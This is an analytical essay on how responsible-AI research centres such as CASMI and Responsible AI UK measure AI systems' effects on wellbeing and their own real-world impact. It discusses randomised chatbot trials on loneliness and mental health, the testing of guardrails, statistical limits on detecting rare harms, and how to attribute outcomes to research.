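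| Capability | Measure | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full life | QALYs saved | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| Bodily integrity | Change in people's sense of security | +2.3 | +1.4 |
| Affiliation | Discomfort about privacy, out of 10 | 7 | 3 |

Product A saves nearly a quarter more QALYs than product B. Jenkins and Nericcio conclude that this gain is marginal and that product A reduces privacy far more, but whether the gain is marginal depends on how much a QALY matters compared with four points of discomfort. The privacy measure is also doubtful because it is based on discomfort, and someone who doesn't know a camera has scanned her face feels none.

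### Who sets the weights?

Jenkins and Nericcio leave the weighing to a later step, multi-criteria decision analysis, a set of methods for choosing between options that differ in several ways. They put this step outside the scope of their project and say that some intuitive judgement will always remain. In practice, whoever makes the decision sets the weights. In the case studies, this is a purchasing officer or a company director, never a patient, a prisoner or a person whose face is being scanned. The scorecard is meant to take a non-expert only a few hours, which leaves little time to consult the people affected.

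An assessment of wellbeing depends a good deal on whether a gain in one capability can make up for a loss in another. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) cites research by Liu and colleagues on people who use companion chatbots, which are designed to act as a friend or partner. Among them were "satisfied dependents", who reported less loneliness but also more problematic use. An evaluator who gives most weight to affiliation might conclude that the chatbot is good for these people, while one who cares more about practical reason might conclude the opposite.

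Adding up the scores would assume that enough comfort can make up for any loss of independence. That fits poorly with the theory behind the scorecard, in which each capability is valuable in itself and can't be reduced to another. An alternative would be to set a minimum for each capability and reject any system that pushes people below it, whatever its other benefits. Somebody would still have to set the minimums, but people may find it easier to agree on those than on how to weigh loneliness against freedom.

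An AI system can also help some people and harm others. Jenkins and Nericcio suggest using averages to account for differences among users, but an app that slightly cheers up 99 people and drives one to despair could have a good average. A scorecard would need to show the worst outcomes as well.

The weights would matter even more if developers used the scores in training. An expert interviewed by Jenkins and Nericcio said that, given reliable numbers for moral concerns, developers could program a system to maximise or minimise those numbers. The system would then make trade-offs many times a day, using weights its users had never seen.

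### What a questionnaire measures

A wellbeing questionnaire avoids much of this problem by measuring one thing at a time. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, used four such measures. An eight-question scale measured loneliness from 1 to 4, and another measured how much people socialised with friends and family, from 0 to 5. The other two covered emotional dependence, such as distress at being separated from the chatbot, and problematic use, meaning compulsive use that damages a person's life. Loneliness and socialising need separate scales because people can socialise often and still feel lonely.

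Researchers call a questionnaire validated when they have evidence that it measures what it is meant to measure, which is known as construct validity. They might check that people with few friends tend to score higher for loneliness and that a person's score stays much the same from one week to the next. A hospital that makes up its own question about loneliness has no such evidence and can't compare its results with anyone else's.

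Even a validated questionnaire records only what people notice and are willing to report. Researchers studying Hammond's example of word completion would do better to ask about autonomy (the sense of acting on one's own choices) than about mood.

A quicker method is to rate the chatbot's behaviour without studying its users. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* describes a platform for evaluating whether a model's behaviour supports or undermines people. Developers could run this kind of test before release, but good behaviour does not guarantee that users will benefit. In the study by Fang and colleagues, 47% of the text chatbot's messages were empathetic, compared with 29% for a version with a neutral voice, but people who used text did not end up less lonely.

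### Four randomised trials

To find out whether a chatbot changes wellbeing, researchers need to randomly assign who uses it or which version they use. Otherwise the groups may differ from the start.

Fang and colleagues did this with three versions of ChatGPT. The team of 11 came from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and included four OpenAI employees. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) describes a trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot that Dartmouth researchers built. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested Flourish, an app in which a chatbot called Sunnie coaches students. Two of the researchers work for the app's maker and sit on its board, and a third advises the company and owns shares in it. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues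 (2026) instead blocked people's access to AI.

| Trial | Participants | Length | What differed between groups | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 981 adults using ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | 4 weeks | Text, neutral voice or engaging voice, and the topic of conversation | No significant effect of the assigned version or topic |
| Dartmouth | 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder | 4 weeks, then 4 weeks without reminders | Therabot or a waiting list | Depressive symptoms fell by 51% among users with depression |
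| Cachia and colleagues | 486 students | 6 weeks | Flourish or a waiting list | Slightly better mood and less loneliness, no effect on depression or anxiety |
| Zhao and colleagues | 625 regular ChatGPT users | 2 weeks, with a survey 2 weeks later | No AI assistants for 14 days or for one day | Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more |

A standard deviation measures how widely people's scores are spread, and researchers use it to compare results from different questionnaires. A fall of 0.10 standard deviations in loneliness is small. A person of average loneliness would become less lonely than about 54% of people. On the four-point scale in the MIT and OpenAI study, the fall would be about 0.08 of a point.

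The result for that study comes from its revised abstract. In the first version, published in March 2025, Fang and colleagues reported that people who used either voice were less lonely and less dependent than people who used text. But that analysis compared people who had spent equal time with the chatbot, and the voices had made people talk for longer. If an engaging voice keeps lonely people talking, matching users by time compares different kinds of people and loses the benefit of random assignment.

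The study's results also apply only to GPT-4o as it was before the flattering update of April 2025.

### Better than what?

Therabot's 51% figure compares users' symptoms at the end of the trial with their symptoms at the start. People often join a trial when they feel at their worst, so some of that improvement would probably have happened without Therabot. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (2025), a pilot of another chatbot, cites an average improvement of 16% among the control groups in studies of therapy. The Therabot trial's own control group is a better guide than that average. Dartmouth says users with eating-disorder symptoms improved significantly more than the controls, and their concerns about weight and body image fell by 19%.

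But a waiting list is a weak comparison because the people on it know they have been given nothing. Therabot's users spent an average of six hours with it, and some of the benefit may have come from the attention or expecting to get better. Cachia and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their trial.

In a trial summarised in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), 183 people spent 21 days either talking to a companion chatbot every day or playing word games. The chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and four weeks later the word games had proved more habit-forming. Stanford Social Innovation Review reports experiments in which companion chatbots did relieve loneliness, over a day and over a week. Both findings could be correct, since a chatbot might comfort someone for an evening without changing how lonely they are a month later.

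The Flourish results are promising but fragile. By the sixth week, students with the app had a better mood than the control group by 0.33 standard deviations, enough to put the average user ahead of about 63% of that group. But Cachia and colleagues tested about a dozen outcomes. If the app had no effect and the outcomes were unrelated, at least one of 12 would still pass the usual significance test 46% of the time (1 − 0.95¹²). Six passed, far more than chance would normally produce, but all six passed narrowly. They included loneliness, belonging and resilience, which tend to change together, so the six results are weaker evidence than six independent findings would be.

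Students became less lonely with Flourish, an AI app, while ChatGPT users became less lonely without AI, probably because of what each product replaced. Flourish prompts students to compliment someone or have a meaningful conversation. People often ask ChatGPT questions they might otherwise have asked a colleague. When Zhao and colleagues asked people how their social lives had changed without AI, 7.7% of the answers described turning to others for help or company that they would otherwise have sought from AI. The group without AI also had more conversations in person, and did not spend significantly more or less time working.

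The effect on loneliness was still there two weeks after people could use AI again, at 0.16 standard deviations. By then, those who had given up AI for a fortnight also reported more autonomy and more confidence in their abilities, by 0.18 standard deviations each. Of the results from these trials, the one on autonomy is the most relevant to Hammond's worry about people making fewer of their own decisions. But it had not been significant at the end of the fortnight, and only about 76% of the group that gave up AI for two weeks answered the later survey, compared with 66% of the other group. If the people who had found the fortnight unpleasant were less likely to reply, the benefits would look larger than they were.

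Participants also knew which group they were in, and had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week. The people most attached to their chatbots, for whom stopping might matter most, may have refused. Among those who took part, Zhao and colleagues found no effect on emotional state or broader psychological wellbeing during the two weeks.

### Why lonely heavy users prove little

The best-known finding from the MIT and OpenAI study is that people who spent more time talking to ChatGPT were lonelier at the end, saw other people less, and scored higher for dependence and problematic use. The links were weak for loneliness (a regression coefficient of 0.03, where 0 means no link) and somewhat stronger for dependence (0.10). Fang and colleagues asked everyone to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and let them continue as long as they liked. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day,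 with individual averages ranging from one minute to nearly 28.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant a version of the chatbot, but participants chose how long to use it. Suppose a man's girlfriend leaves him in the second week, and he becomes lonelier and has more free evenings to chat. His data would show heavy use and rising loneliness, although the break-up caused both. Or loneliness itself might have led him to use the chatbot more. Fang and colleagues controlled for how lonely people were at the start, but that doesn't account for later events such as the break-up. According to MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI Study Finds Links Between ChatGPT Use and Loneliness*, Fang was wary of what people might conclude from the finding.

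Surveys have the same weakness, and it is usually worse. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) looked for links between companionship and wellbeing among 1,131 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) states in its full title that sustained companionship "predicts" lower wellbeing through less contact with people, but one thing can predict another without causing it.

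CASMI's scorecard could lead evaluators to make this mistake. Jenkins and Nericcio discuss young people who feel lonely because of social media but remain free to see their friends. They suggest that if people do less of something that indicates a capability, and this correlates over time with an AI system's impact, it is plausible to say the system has reduced that capability. An evaluator who followed this suggestion would blame ChatGPT for the man's break-up.

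The trial in which people gave up AI is better evidence because the people who stopped were chosen at random. It supports the view that using AI makes people slightly lonelier, but not that each extra minute of use makes them lonelier still. If each minute did add to loneliness, the heaviest users should have benefited most from stopping, and Zhao and colleagues found no sign of that. People with older ChatGPT accounts did benefit more. They may have used AI in more of their routines, or early adopters may differ from other people in some way unrelated to AI.

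### Has anyone tested a guardrail?

Researchers must randomly assign people to use the same system with or without a guardrail to measure the guardrail's effect on wellbeing. None of the four trials did this, and published chatbot trials that did are hard to find.

Therabot's guardrails included a button to call the emergency services or a crisis line, which it offered when it detected signs of suicidal thoughts. The research team also monitored the conversations. Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau report in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* that staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns and corrected 13 of the chatbot's replies. The trial compared people who had Therabot with all of these guardrails to people on a waiting list who had neither, so its results don't show how users would have done without the button or the staff.

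That matters when applying the result to an unsupervised product. Michael Heinz, who led the study, told Dartmouth that no generative AI agent was ready to work fully autonomously in mental health. MindSite News' *Chatbot Safety* (2026) warns against treating all chatbots alike, because Therabot was built for psychological support while ChatGPT and Claude were built for general use. It calls the evidence that chatbots are effective for mental health "still thin".

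The MIT and OpenAI study came closest to testing a guardrail, although it was not designed to evaluate a safety measure. Fang and colleagues used different system prompts to make one voice professional and the other emotionally engaging. An operator worried about attachment might well choose the professional voice. People talked to it for slightly less time, 5.6 minutes a day compared with 6.2 for the engaging voice. But the professional voice failed to offer support in 12.6% of its messages, compared with 8.3% for the engaging voice, and it overlooked a user's distress slightly more often. The revised abstract reports no significant effect on wellbeing. The study does show that a university team can randomly assign system prompts if the company cooperates.

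Other studies have examined guardrails without measuring their effect on people's wellbeing. The pilot in *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* found that automatic guardrails seemed accurate at detecting risky messages and passing them on. It compared its users' improvement with that of control groups from other researchers' trials, so it can't show whether the guardrails contributed to the improvement.

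*Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)* describes a tool that encourages people at risk of suicide to use crisis services. Participants found it easy to use but were less satisfied with it, possibly because some were sceptical of crisis lines. The researchers also checked for a side effect that a benchmark would not reveal. People who disliked the prompts might learn to avoid them by hiding their intentions, which would make reported intent fall during the study, but the researchers found no such fall.

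Testing on simulated patients is safer than testing on real ones, but it may never trigger the guardrail. In *Large Language Model–Based Behavioral Activation Chatbot for Young People With Depression*, clinical experts rated 48 sessions between a chatbot and artificial users, and gave 44 of them the highest possible mark for safety. The artificial users with severe depression were designed to include suicidality, but none disclosed a suicidal thought, so the crisis protocol was never triggered. The ratings suggest that ordinary conversations were safe, but they don't show how the chatbot would handle a crisis.

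### A trial that would work

Many guardrails could be tested on ordinary users with little risk. For example, to test whether a reminder to take a break after 30 minutes makes people less lonely, an operator could randomly choose which users are set to receive it and give everyone a loneliness questionnaire at the start and after four weeks. Researchers would then compare the two groups as assigned, including people in the reminder group who never talked for 30 minutes and so never saw it. Comparing only those who saw the reminder with everyone else would again mix its effect with differences between heavy and light users.

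If it compared only final scores, the trial would need about 1,570 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.10 standard deviations. Using each person's starting score would reduce that number considerably, and so would asking people several times, as Zhao and colleagues did. Paying 3,140 people $40 each would cost $125,600, nearly half of the largest grant CASMI offered in 2022. A centre could afford that, though it would have little left for salaries.

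A company could measure how guardrails affect wellbeing more cheaply than a university could. OpenAI already compares versions of ChatGPT in A/B tests and could add a wellbeing questionnaire to one of those tests. A university team without a company's help could build its own chatbot on a commercial model and vary the guardrails itself, although people might use an unfamiliar research app differently from the chatbot they use every day.

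### People at risk

The guardrails that matter most are harder to test, because researchers can't ethically turn off a crisis filter for suicidal people to measure its effect on deaths. Random assignment is usually defensible only when experts don't know which group will do better.

Teams that work with vulnerable people therefore add safeguards. In *Collective Voice* (2025), a study of chatbots for people with eating disorders, two of the researchers monitored the conversations every day and were ready to intervene if anything was life-threatening or encouraged self-harm. They did not immediately correct ordinary misinformation, because they wanted to see how people dealt with it. *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care* reports a pilot in which therapists could monitor the chatbot's exchanges with students, and the chatbot flagged any mention of self-harm or abuse for a person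 to follow up.

Having staff read conversations and call participants at risk is the right thing to do, but it would interfere with a trial of a guardrail. Suppose half the participants have a crisis filter and half don't, while staff read every conversation in both groups. When someone without the filter writes that she wants to die, a member of staff calls her. Both groups stay safe, so the filter looks useless, even though it might save her life outside the trial, where nobody is reading.

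Researchers also protect vulnerable people by excluding them from tests. *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care* mentions a hospital pilot that excluded high-risk patients, such as those with active psychosis. *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026) reports a test of a voice assistant with two layers of safety measures on people aged 65 to 80. The researchers chose to find its faults before trying it with people who have cognitive impairments. That order makes sense, but good results from the first group may not hold for people with cognitive impairments.

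Some of these difficulties can be avoided. A trial can give everyone the existing crisis filter and give randomly chosen users something new as well, such as an offer to connect them to a counsellor. It can also compare two guardrails that experts consider equally promising, such as showing a helpline number immediately or asking a few questions first. An operator introducing a guardrail gradually can randomly choose which regions get it first, so that no one is refused protection that was otherwise available. In each case, an independent committee should be able to stop the trial early if one group is clearly doing worse.

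### Harm too rare to see

Small trials often miss rare harms. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* reviewed studies of therapy chatbots and found that none reported a serious adverse event directly attributable to a chatbot, but that reporting of adverse events was inconsistent and often missing.

Suppose that a trial follows 1,000 users carefully and none of them comes to serious harm. The true rate of harm could still be above zero. If each user has a probability *p* of being harmed, and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no harm among *n* users is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that remains reasonably compatible with the result is the one that makes this chance 5%:

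(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

For 1,000 users, the upper limit is 3 ÷ 1,000, or 0.3%. If 100 million people used the same chatbot, a rate of 0.3% would mean 300,000 people seriously harmed. The real number could be zero, but the trial can't rule out 300,000.

The limit falls slowly as trials grow:

| Users followed without serious harm | Upper limit on the rate | People harmed among 100 million at that rate |
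|---|---|---|
| 106 (as many as used Therabot in its trial) | 2.8% | 2.8 million |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1,000 |

Even these limits are too optimistic if the trial excluded the people most at risk, lasted a month when real use lasts for years, or lost track of any participants. In the study of older adults, 98 people enrolled, but the analysis covered only the 80 who completed all three days. People may leave a study because the chatbot upset them, though most who leave are probably bored or busy.

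Showing that a guardrail reduces a rare harm takes even more people. If one user in 10,000 comes to serious harm without the guardrail, and the guardrail halves that rate, a trial would need about 470,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. No university centre could recruit that many. An operator with 100 million users could enrol that many quickly, but it would need a way to find out who had been harmed, which is difficult because people in serious trouble may stop logging in.

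## How do the centres measure their own success?

Centres have to show their funders that they do some good, even without very large trials. Most of the figures they publish count their own output, such as papers, courses and events. A few measure what other people did with the work, and almost none measure how it affected those people's lives.

### From a grant to a patient

Evaluators often describe research as a chain from inputs to outputs, outcomes and impact. Inputs are what a centre uses, such as money and researchers' time. Outputs are what it produces, outcomes are what others do differently because of those outputs, and impact is how people's lives change as a result.

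Suppose a university spends a $275,000 grant on a test that clinics can use to check whether skin-cancer software works with their own cameras. The grant is the input and the published test is the output. An outcome would be a clinic running the test and rejecting a faulty program. The impact would be a patient then getting an early diagnosis that the program would have missed.

Of 200 clinics that download the test, perhaps 30 run it, five find a fault and three act on it. The centre can count downloads on its own website, but it would have to ask the clinics to find out how many acted on a fault.

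Counting only changed behaviour can also overstate success, because the change may not help anyone. In two online experiments that CASMI lists among its results, Maria De-Arteaga and Kenneth Holstein drew people's attention to relevant facts that an AI model did not have access to. According to CASMI, the prompts could change how people combined the model's predictions with those facts, but did not always lead to better predictions.

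### What CASMI counts

CASMI's "Outcomes" page lists outputs. In July 2026 it had 36 entries: 22 journal articles and conference items, 10 preprints (papers that researchers post before peer review) and four reports. It also linked to the software for the hiring audit. The 22 articles and conference items include the papers that present the Situate AI Guidebook and the audit tool Virny.

The average of about $194,000 per entry, from dividing UL's $7 million by 36, means very little because other funders paid for some of the work and one report dates from September 2021, five months before UL and Northwestern announced the centre. The entries also vary widely, from a proposal for a discussion group at a conference to a randomised experiment on training people to use AI predictions when they screen reports of child maltreatment.

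None of the 36 descriptions mentions a company or agency that changed a product. The entry for Wikibench, a system that lets Wikipedia's community build the data sets for evaluating AI tools on the site, comes closest. In a field study, participants used it to refine label definitions and decide which data to include, work that developers usually do alone. The entry does not say whether Wikipedia's moderation tools improved.

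CASMI also won a Chicago Innovation Award in November 2024, as one of 22 winners from 350 nominations, according to CASMI's *News*. Hammond gave many press interviews that year, including several with the New York Times and CNN. Neither the award nor the interviews have a place on the chain, although the publicity may help the work reach people who can use it.

### Did CASMI carry out its plan?

A centre's own plans offer a simple test, since it either did what it proposed or didn't. CASMI ended the report on its June 2024 workshop with three next steps:

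1. Gather cases of harm through professional organisations, and give their members a tool for writing scenarios.
2. Have people with suitable skills check and analyse the cases, starting with Northwestern's schools of law, medicine and journalism.
3. Recruit editors to write up the cases for different readers, with case studies for businesses, design documents for developers, policy briefs for regulators and descriptions for practitioners.

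The third step was a good way to turn outputs into outcomes. In the workshop's story, Bill Howard's skin cancer went unnoticed because a model had been trained on data from a different kind of machine. A developer needs to know how to check for that mismatch, while a hospital manager needs one question to ask the seller. Neither is likely to find this in a workshop report of nearly 50 pages.

CASMI does not report on its pages that it carried out any of the three steps, and as of July 2026 the newest entry on its outcomes page was the workshop report. The work may have gone ahead without an announcement, perhaps in a Northwestern classroom, or it may have stopped when UL's original commitment ended.

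### Papers and patents in Madras

When CeRAI opened in 2023, India Today NE reported that its primary objective was to produce high-quality research outputs, such as articles in high-impact journals, white papers and patents. The centre also hoped to have an immediate effect on how organisations deploy AI in India, but the announcement included no measure of this.

Publication in a good journal shows that other researchers found the work sound and interesting. But making publication the main objective may steer researchers away from useful work that is hard to publish. For example, retesting last year's diagnostic software to see whether the maker has fixed it could be very useful to a hospital in Chennai, even if the results were of little interest to a journal editor.

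Patents are an even stranger measure for a centre that wants safer AI. A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention, so a patented safety method could spread more slowly than a free one. Patents can make sense when a company would pay to develop a method only if its rivals couldn't copy it. Judging whether a patent helped would require knowing who licensed it and what they built.

### Responsible AI UK's annual report

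Responsible AI UK (RAi UK), a research network led from the University of Southampton, publishes far more about its results. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2025) describes individual projects and gives totals from Researchfish, an online system in which researchers report the results of their own grants. The table places some of the report's claims on the chain.

| Claim | Place on the chain | What remains unknown |
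|---|---|---|
| £1.9 million in future funding | Input | Whether the earlier money did any good |
| 157 publications | Output | Who used them |
| 432 engagement activities | Output | Whether anyone acted on what they heard |
| 56,000 views of eight courses on AI and law | Output | How many people finished a course |
| 36 influences on policy | Possibly outcomes | What the policymakers changed |
| Five police forces reviewing guidance | Not yet an outcome | Whether any force will adopt it |
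| Open University's adoption of a framework for AI in teaching | Outcome | Whether students learn more |
| Better results from AI tools in three NHS trusts | Outcome | How anyone measured the improvement |

Most of the Researchfish totals do not measure the "significant real-world impact" that RAi UK says they do. Future funding is an especially doubtful sign of success, because it shows only that another funder was willing to pay. The amount is also unclear, since RAi UK estimates its follow-on funding at £3 million or more elsewhere in the same report. Researchers may not have entered every grant in Researchfish by August 2025, when RAi UK took the figures.

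The 36 influences on policy could be important, but RAi UK does not list them. It does list its responses to government consultations on subjects such as copyright and human rights. These responses are outputs, and they lead to an outcome only if officials write a different rule because of them.

The strongest claim in the report concerns AdSoLve, a project led from Queen Mary University of London on the limits of language models in medicine and law. RAi UK says that three NHS trusts tried the project's toolkit, that "identified demographic bias" in diagnostic tools fell by 15%, and that clinicians' confidence in the tools' findings rose by 20%. If a program missed a disease in 20% of women and 10% of men, a 15% cut would narrow that gap from 10 percentage points to 8.5. But RAi UK doesn't define the bias, say how many clinicians answered, or cite a study. The rise in confidence might even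 be a bad sign, since doctors at CASMI's workshop were worried about relying too much on AI. RAi UK also claims that patients received more equitable care, but it gives no data on patients.

The Open University has adopted SAGE-RAI, a framework for using generative AI in teaching, which is a clear change in practice. But the university also led the project, so its adoption is weaker evidence that an institution with no stake in the framework would choose it. The Open Data Institute has also added the work to its training. The researchers compared AI-guided teaching with traditional methods on real learners, which is the right test, but the annual report does not give the result.

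Other projects had a wide reach. One team posted a handbook on teaching about AI to every secondary school in Scotland in August 2025, but that doesn't show whether teachers have used it. The same team built a website where teachers can review materials they have tried in class, and those reviews could provide some evidence of use. Another project, AEGIS, led to a technical standard on AI that imitates empathy, but the standard will protect users only if companies follow it.

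Each of the larger case studies describes the project's achievements, but none has a section on what failed. In a programme with 28 projects, some toolkits probably went unused, and other centres could learn from knowing which ones.

### Why good work goes unused

Much of the explanation lies inside the organisations that might use the research. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 interview, survey and observational studies of people who work on AI. These practitioners had limited training and uneven support from their employers, and lacked methods that suited their daily work.

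Academic methods can be a poor fit for a company's engineering, and one practitioner in *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization* (2024) complained that researchers often ignore this. For example, a lender that wants to correct its software's bias against older applicants may need many teams to agree to change how the model learns, but only one to agree to adjust the model's scores afterwards. A university team could publish an excellent method for changing how the model learns that no company uses.

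Staff may also think responsible AI doesn't apply to their work. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) describes work with a technology organisation that wanted all its teams to adopt responsible-AI processes. It reports that staff resistance to using the tools was a more pressing problem than refining them. The evidence comes from observing meetings, informal conversations and five interviews at one organisation, so it can't show how common this resistance is. But it fits with Ruster's literature review in *Responsible AI Practices*, which identifies the perception that technology is neutral as one of four common barriers. The others are a lack of power to act, the division of AI work into separate parts, and organisational culture.

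Incentives can stop even people who care about responsible AI from practising it. In *The Responsible AI Ecosystem*, Tollon and Vallor (2025) imagine a team leader who can win promotion only by rushing a product to market over her team's objections. A better toolkit would not help her much. They recommend relying less on fixed toolkits and more on monitoring what systems do after release. Their study is a history of the field for BRAID, a British research programme based at the University of Edinburgh, and its lessons are their own judgements rather than survey results.

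Someone also needs the authority to apply the research. techUK, a trade body for British technology companies, argues that regulatory requirements remain "merely aspirational" without specialists to put them into practice. Companies can cut or reassign those specialists. Microsoft laid off its entire Ethics and Society team, although it kept a separate Office of Responsible AI, and Meta moved most of its responsible-AI experts into the team that builds its generative products. An outcome that a centre recorded one year may therefore no longer hold the next, so a claim that a company "uses" a tool should include a date.

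### What public funders ask for

The main public funders look at more than the number of papers. The US National Science Foundation judges proposals on their intellectual merit and their "broader impacts", or potential benefit to society. It also decides whether to renew its AI institutes, and has renewed the one in Austin. Renewal suggests that the foundation was satisfied with the research, but an institute could be renewed for excellent mathematics even if its work had changed nothing outside the laboratory.

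Britain's Research Excellence Framework, which grades university research, comes closer to measuring outcomes. Universities submit impact case studies, which must describe an effect outside academia, link it to specific research and provide evidence that assessors can check. AdSoLve's 15% would need much stronger evidence to do well under those rules. But universities choose which cases to submit, so the results show their best work rather than their typical work.

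RAi UK also funds Enterprise Fellowships, which help researchers start companies. It forecast applicants' success by judging their innovation, commercial credibility, ambition, feasibility and fit with responsible AI. One of the three fellowships went to a tool for predicting dementia, where a company's commercial success would not by itself show that patients had benefited.

### Did the study cause the change?

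The attribution problem is the difficulty of knowing whether a centre's work caused a later improvement. For example, a New York University audit found that the hiring program Crystal gave applicants different scores when they saved a CV as a PDF. If Crystal stopped doing this, the audit might be the reason, but a customer might have complained about the same fault, or Crystal's engineers might have replaced the software that reads PDFs for unrelated reasons.

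The fact that a repair followed an audit is the weakest evidence that the audit led to it, because companies change their software constantly. An internal company record, such as an engineer's note citing the audit as the reason for the repair, would be much better. Public statements need some caution, because a company may deny outside influence to avoid admitting fault or, to look good, may thank a university it ignored.

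When no such record exists, the pattern of repairs can help show whether a study led to them. If a company fixed the four faults in a published study and left four similar ones that the study had missed, the study most likely prompted the repairs. If ten products had the same fault and only the five that the researchers named were repaired within a year, general improvement in the industry would be a poor explanation.

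Researchers could also test whether their fault reports lead to repairs by staggering them. If a team found minor faults in products from 40 companies, it could tell 20 of the companies, chosen at random, in January and the other 20 in April. If 12 companies in the first group and two in the second had made repairs by the end of March, the warnings would probably have caused about ten of the repairs. The team should report dangerous faults to every affected company immediately instead.

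Outcomes often have no single cause. About 100 experts contributed to the first *International AI Safety Report*, and RAi UK's chief executive was a senior adviser. If a government tightened its rules after reading the report, nobody could calculate his share of the credit. RAi UK could reasonably claim to have contributed, provided it said what he contributed and didn't count the whole change as its own. Credit is also hard to divide on joint projects. RAi UK has two with CeRAI, and both centres could count a paper from either project in their totals.

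### One company, followed as far as the record goes

RAKE, a project led by Marina Jirotka at the University of Oxford, left an unusually clear record of its evaluation. The researchers spent four months with Kainos, a company that builds digital services for clients. They surveyed its project managers about their understanding of responsible innovation, then held workshops. For the next eight weeks, the managers used the team's cards, which prompt people to think about a product's effects, in their ordinary client work. They reported back every week and answered another survey at the end.

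The managers used the cards because the researchers had brought them, so the link between research and practice is strong up to this point. The researchers then gave Kainos their findings to help it design a new tool for its managers. The company expected to add this tool to one the managers already used.

RAi UK's published account does not give the survey results or the number of managers, and it does not mention any client's product that turned out differently. The new tool was still a prototype. Papers on the project were due in December 2025 and January 2026 and may fill some of these gaps.

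RAi UK nevertheless claims that RAKE "proves" responsible innovation helps commercial development rather than hindering it. Eight weeks at one company can't prove that, particularly without a comparison. Kainos could have given the cards to a random half of its projects and later compared the two halves by the number of design decisions changed, the number of complaints and whether the work finished on time. Some of the ideas would have spread to the other half through conversations between managers, but the result would still have been far more informative.

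### What is hard to count

Centres can reasonably reply that some of their most valuable results are the people they train. A doctoral student who learns to audit software may join a bank and, ten years later, persuade her colleagues not to use a discriminatory lending model, but that won't appear in any annual report. RAi UK can report that several of its early-career researchers have found permanent posts, including at the universities of Southampton and Liverpool, but they probably haven't done their best work yet.

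Knowledge is just as hard to trace once it is public. An engineer may avoid a bad proxy because of something she heard in a lecture, without knowing which study it came from. Tollon and Vallor give an example of how long such effects can take. They credit the environmental movement of the late twentieth century, including its writers and film-makers, with setting off this century's advances in clean energy. Even if they are right, nobody could measure how much a particular film contributed to those advances.

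Tollon and Vallor also warn that technical experts tend to focus on harms that are easy to count, such as deaths and injuries, and neglect humiliation or injustice. Measures of a centre's success could have the same bias. If funders rewarded only countable results, a centre might drop its work with homeless people for a project with more downloads.

In a paper on CASMI's list, Haoqi Zhang, whose work the centre has supported, argues that some activities, including friendship, art and research, have value regardless of their consequences. This is a good reason to fund philosophy or pure mathematics, but it is less help to a centre that asked for money to make AI safer, because the centre promised a result.

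Impact is hard to count, but a centre that had achieved nothing could say the same. Slow results are also a weaker excuse for some projects than for others. A doctoral student's career takes decades, but a police force can decide within a year whether to adopt a set of guidelines.

### Measures that centres could afford

Repeating an audit is probably the best-value way for a centre to measure its success. The audit of Crystal and Humantic AI, for example, was cheap, and anyone can reuse its software. A centre could run the same tests every year and report how many of the faults remained. If the faults had gone, the centre still couldn't be sure that its audit was the reason, but applicants would know that the programs had improved.

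Following up with users is also cheap. RAi UK could ask the five police forces a year later whether they had adopted the guidance and what officers now did differently. It could also contact a random sample of people who had finished one of the law courses. With 400 replies, it could estimate the share who had changed how they check AI-written legal references to within about five percentage points, if those who replied were typical. People exaggerate their own diligence, so a short test with some invented references would be better than asking them.

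Public documents can provide evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's memory. A centre that publishes guidance for government agencies could search the agencies' contracts and impact assessments for its wording. It could then contact the agencies that had copied the text to ask whether they followed the advice, since copying alone wouldn't show that.

To measure the success of its training, a centre could ask former students every few years to describe one decision they had influenced and name a colleague who could confirm it. The answers would favour dramatic stories and people who like their old university, but they would still be more informative than a list of job titles.

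Researchers can measure the impact of some projects properly if they plan for it early. RAi UK intended to start a pilot of responsible AI adoption in one of the NHS's regional care systems in 2026 and then extend it to others. If RAi UK chose the order of the later regions at random, it could compare the early regions with those still waiting. It would need to decide beforehand what to measure, such as missed diagnoses or complaints, so that nobody could pick the most flattering result afterwards.

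Centres could also report what didn't work. If a county tries a set of deliberation questions and drops them after two meetings, the reason may help the next county more than another paper about the questions would. Funders would have to assure centres that they won't lose their grants for admitting failures. Otherwise, centres that fear this will keep measuring their success by the number of papers they publish.
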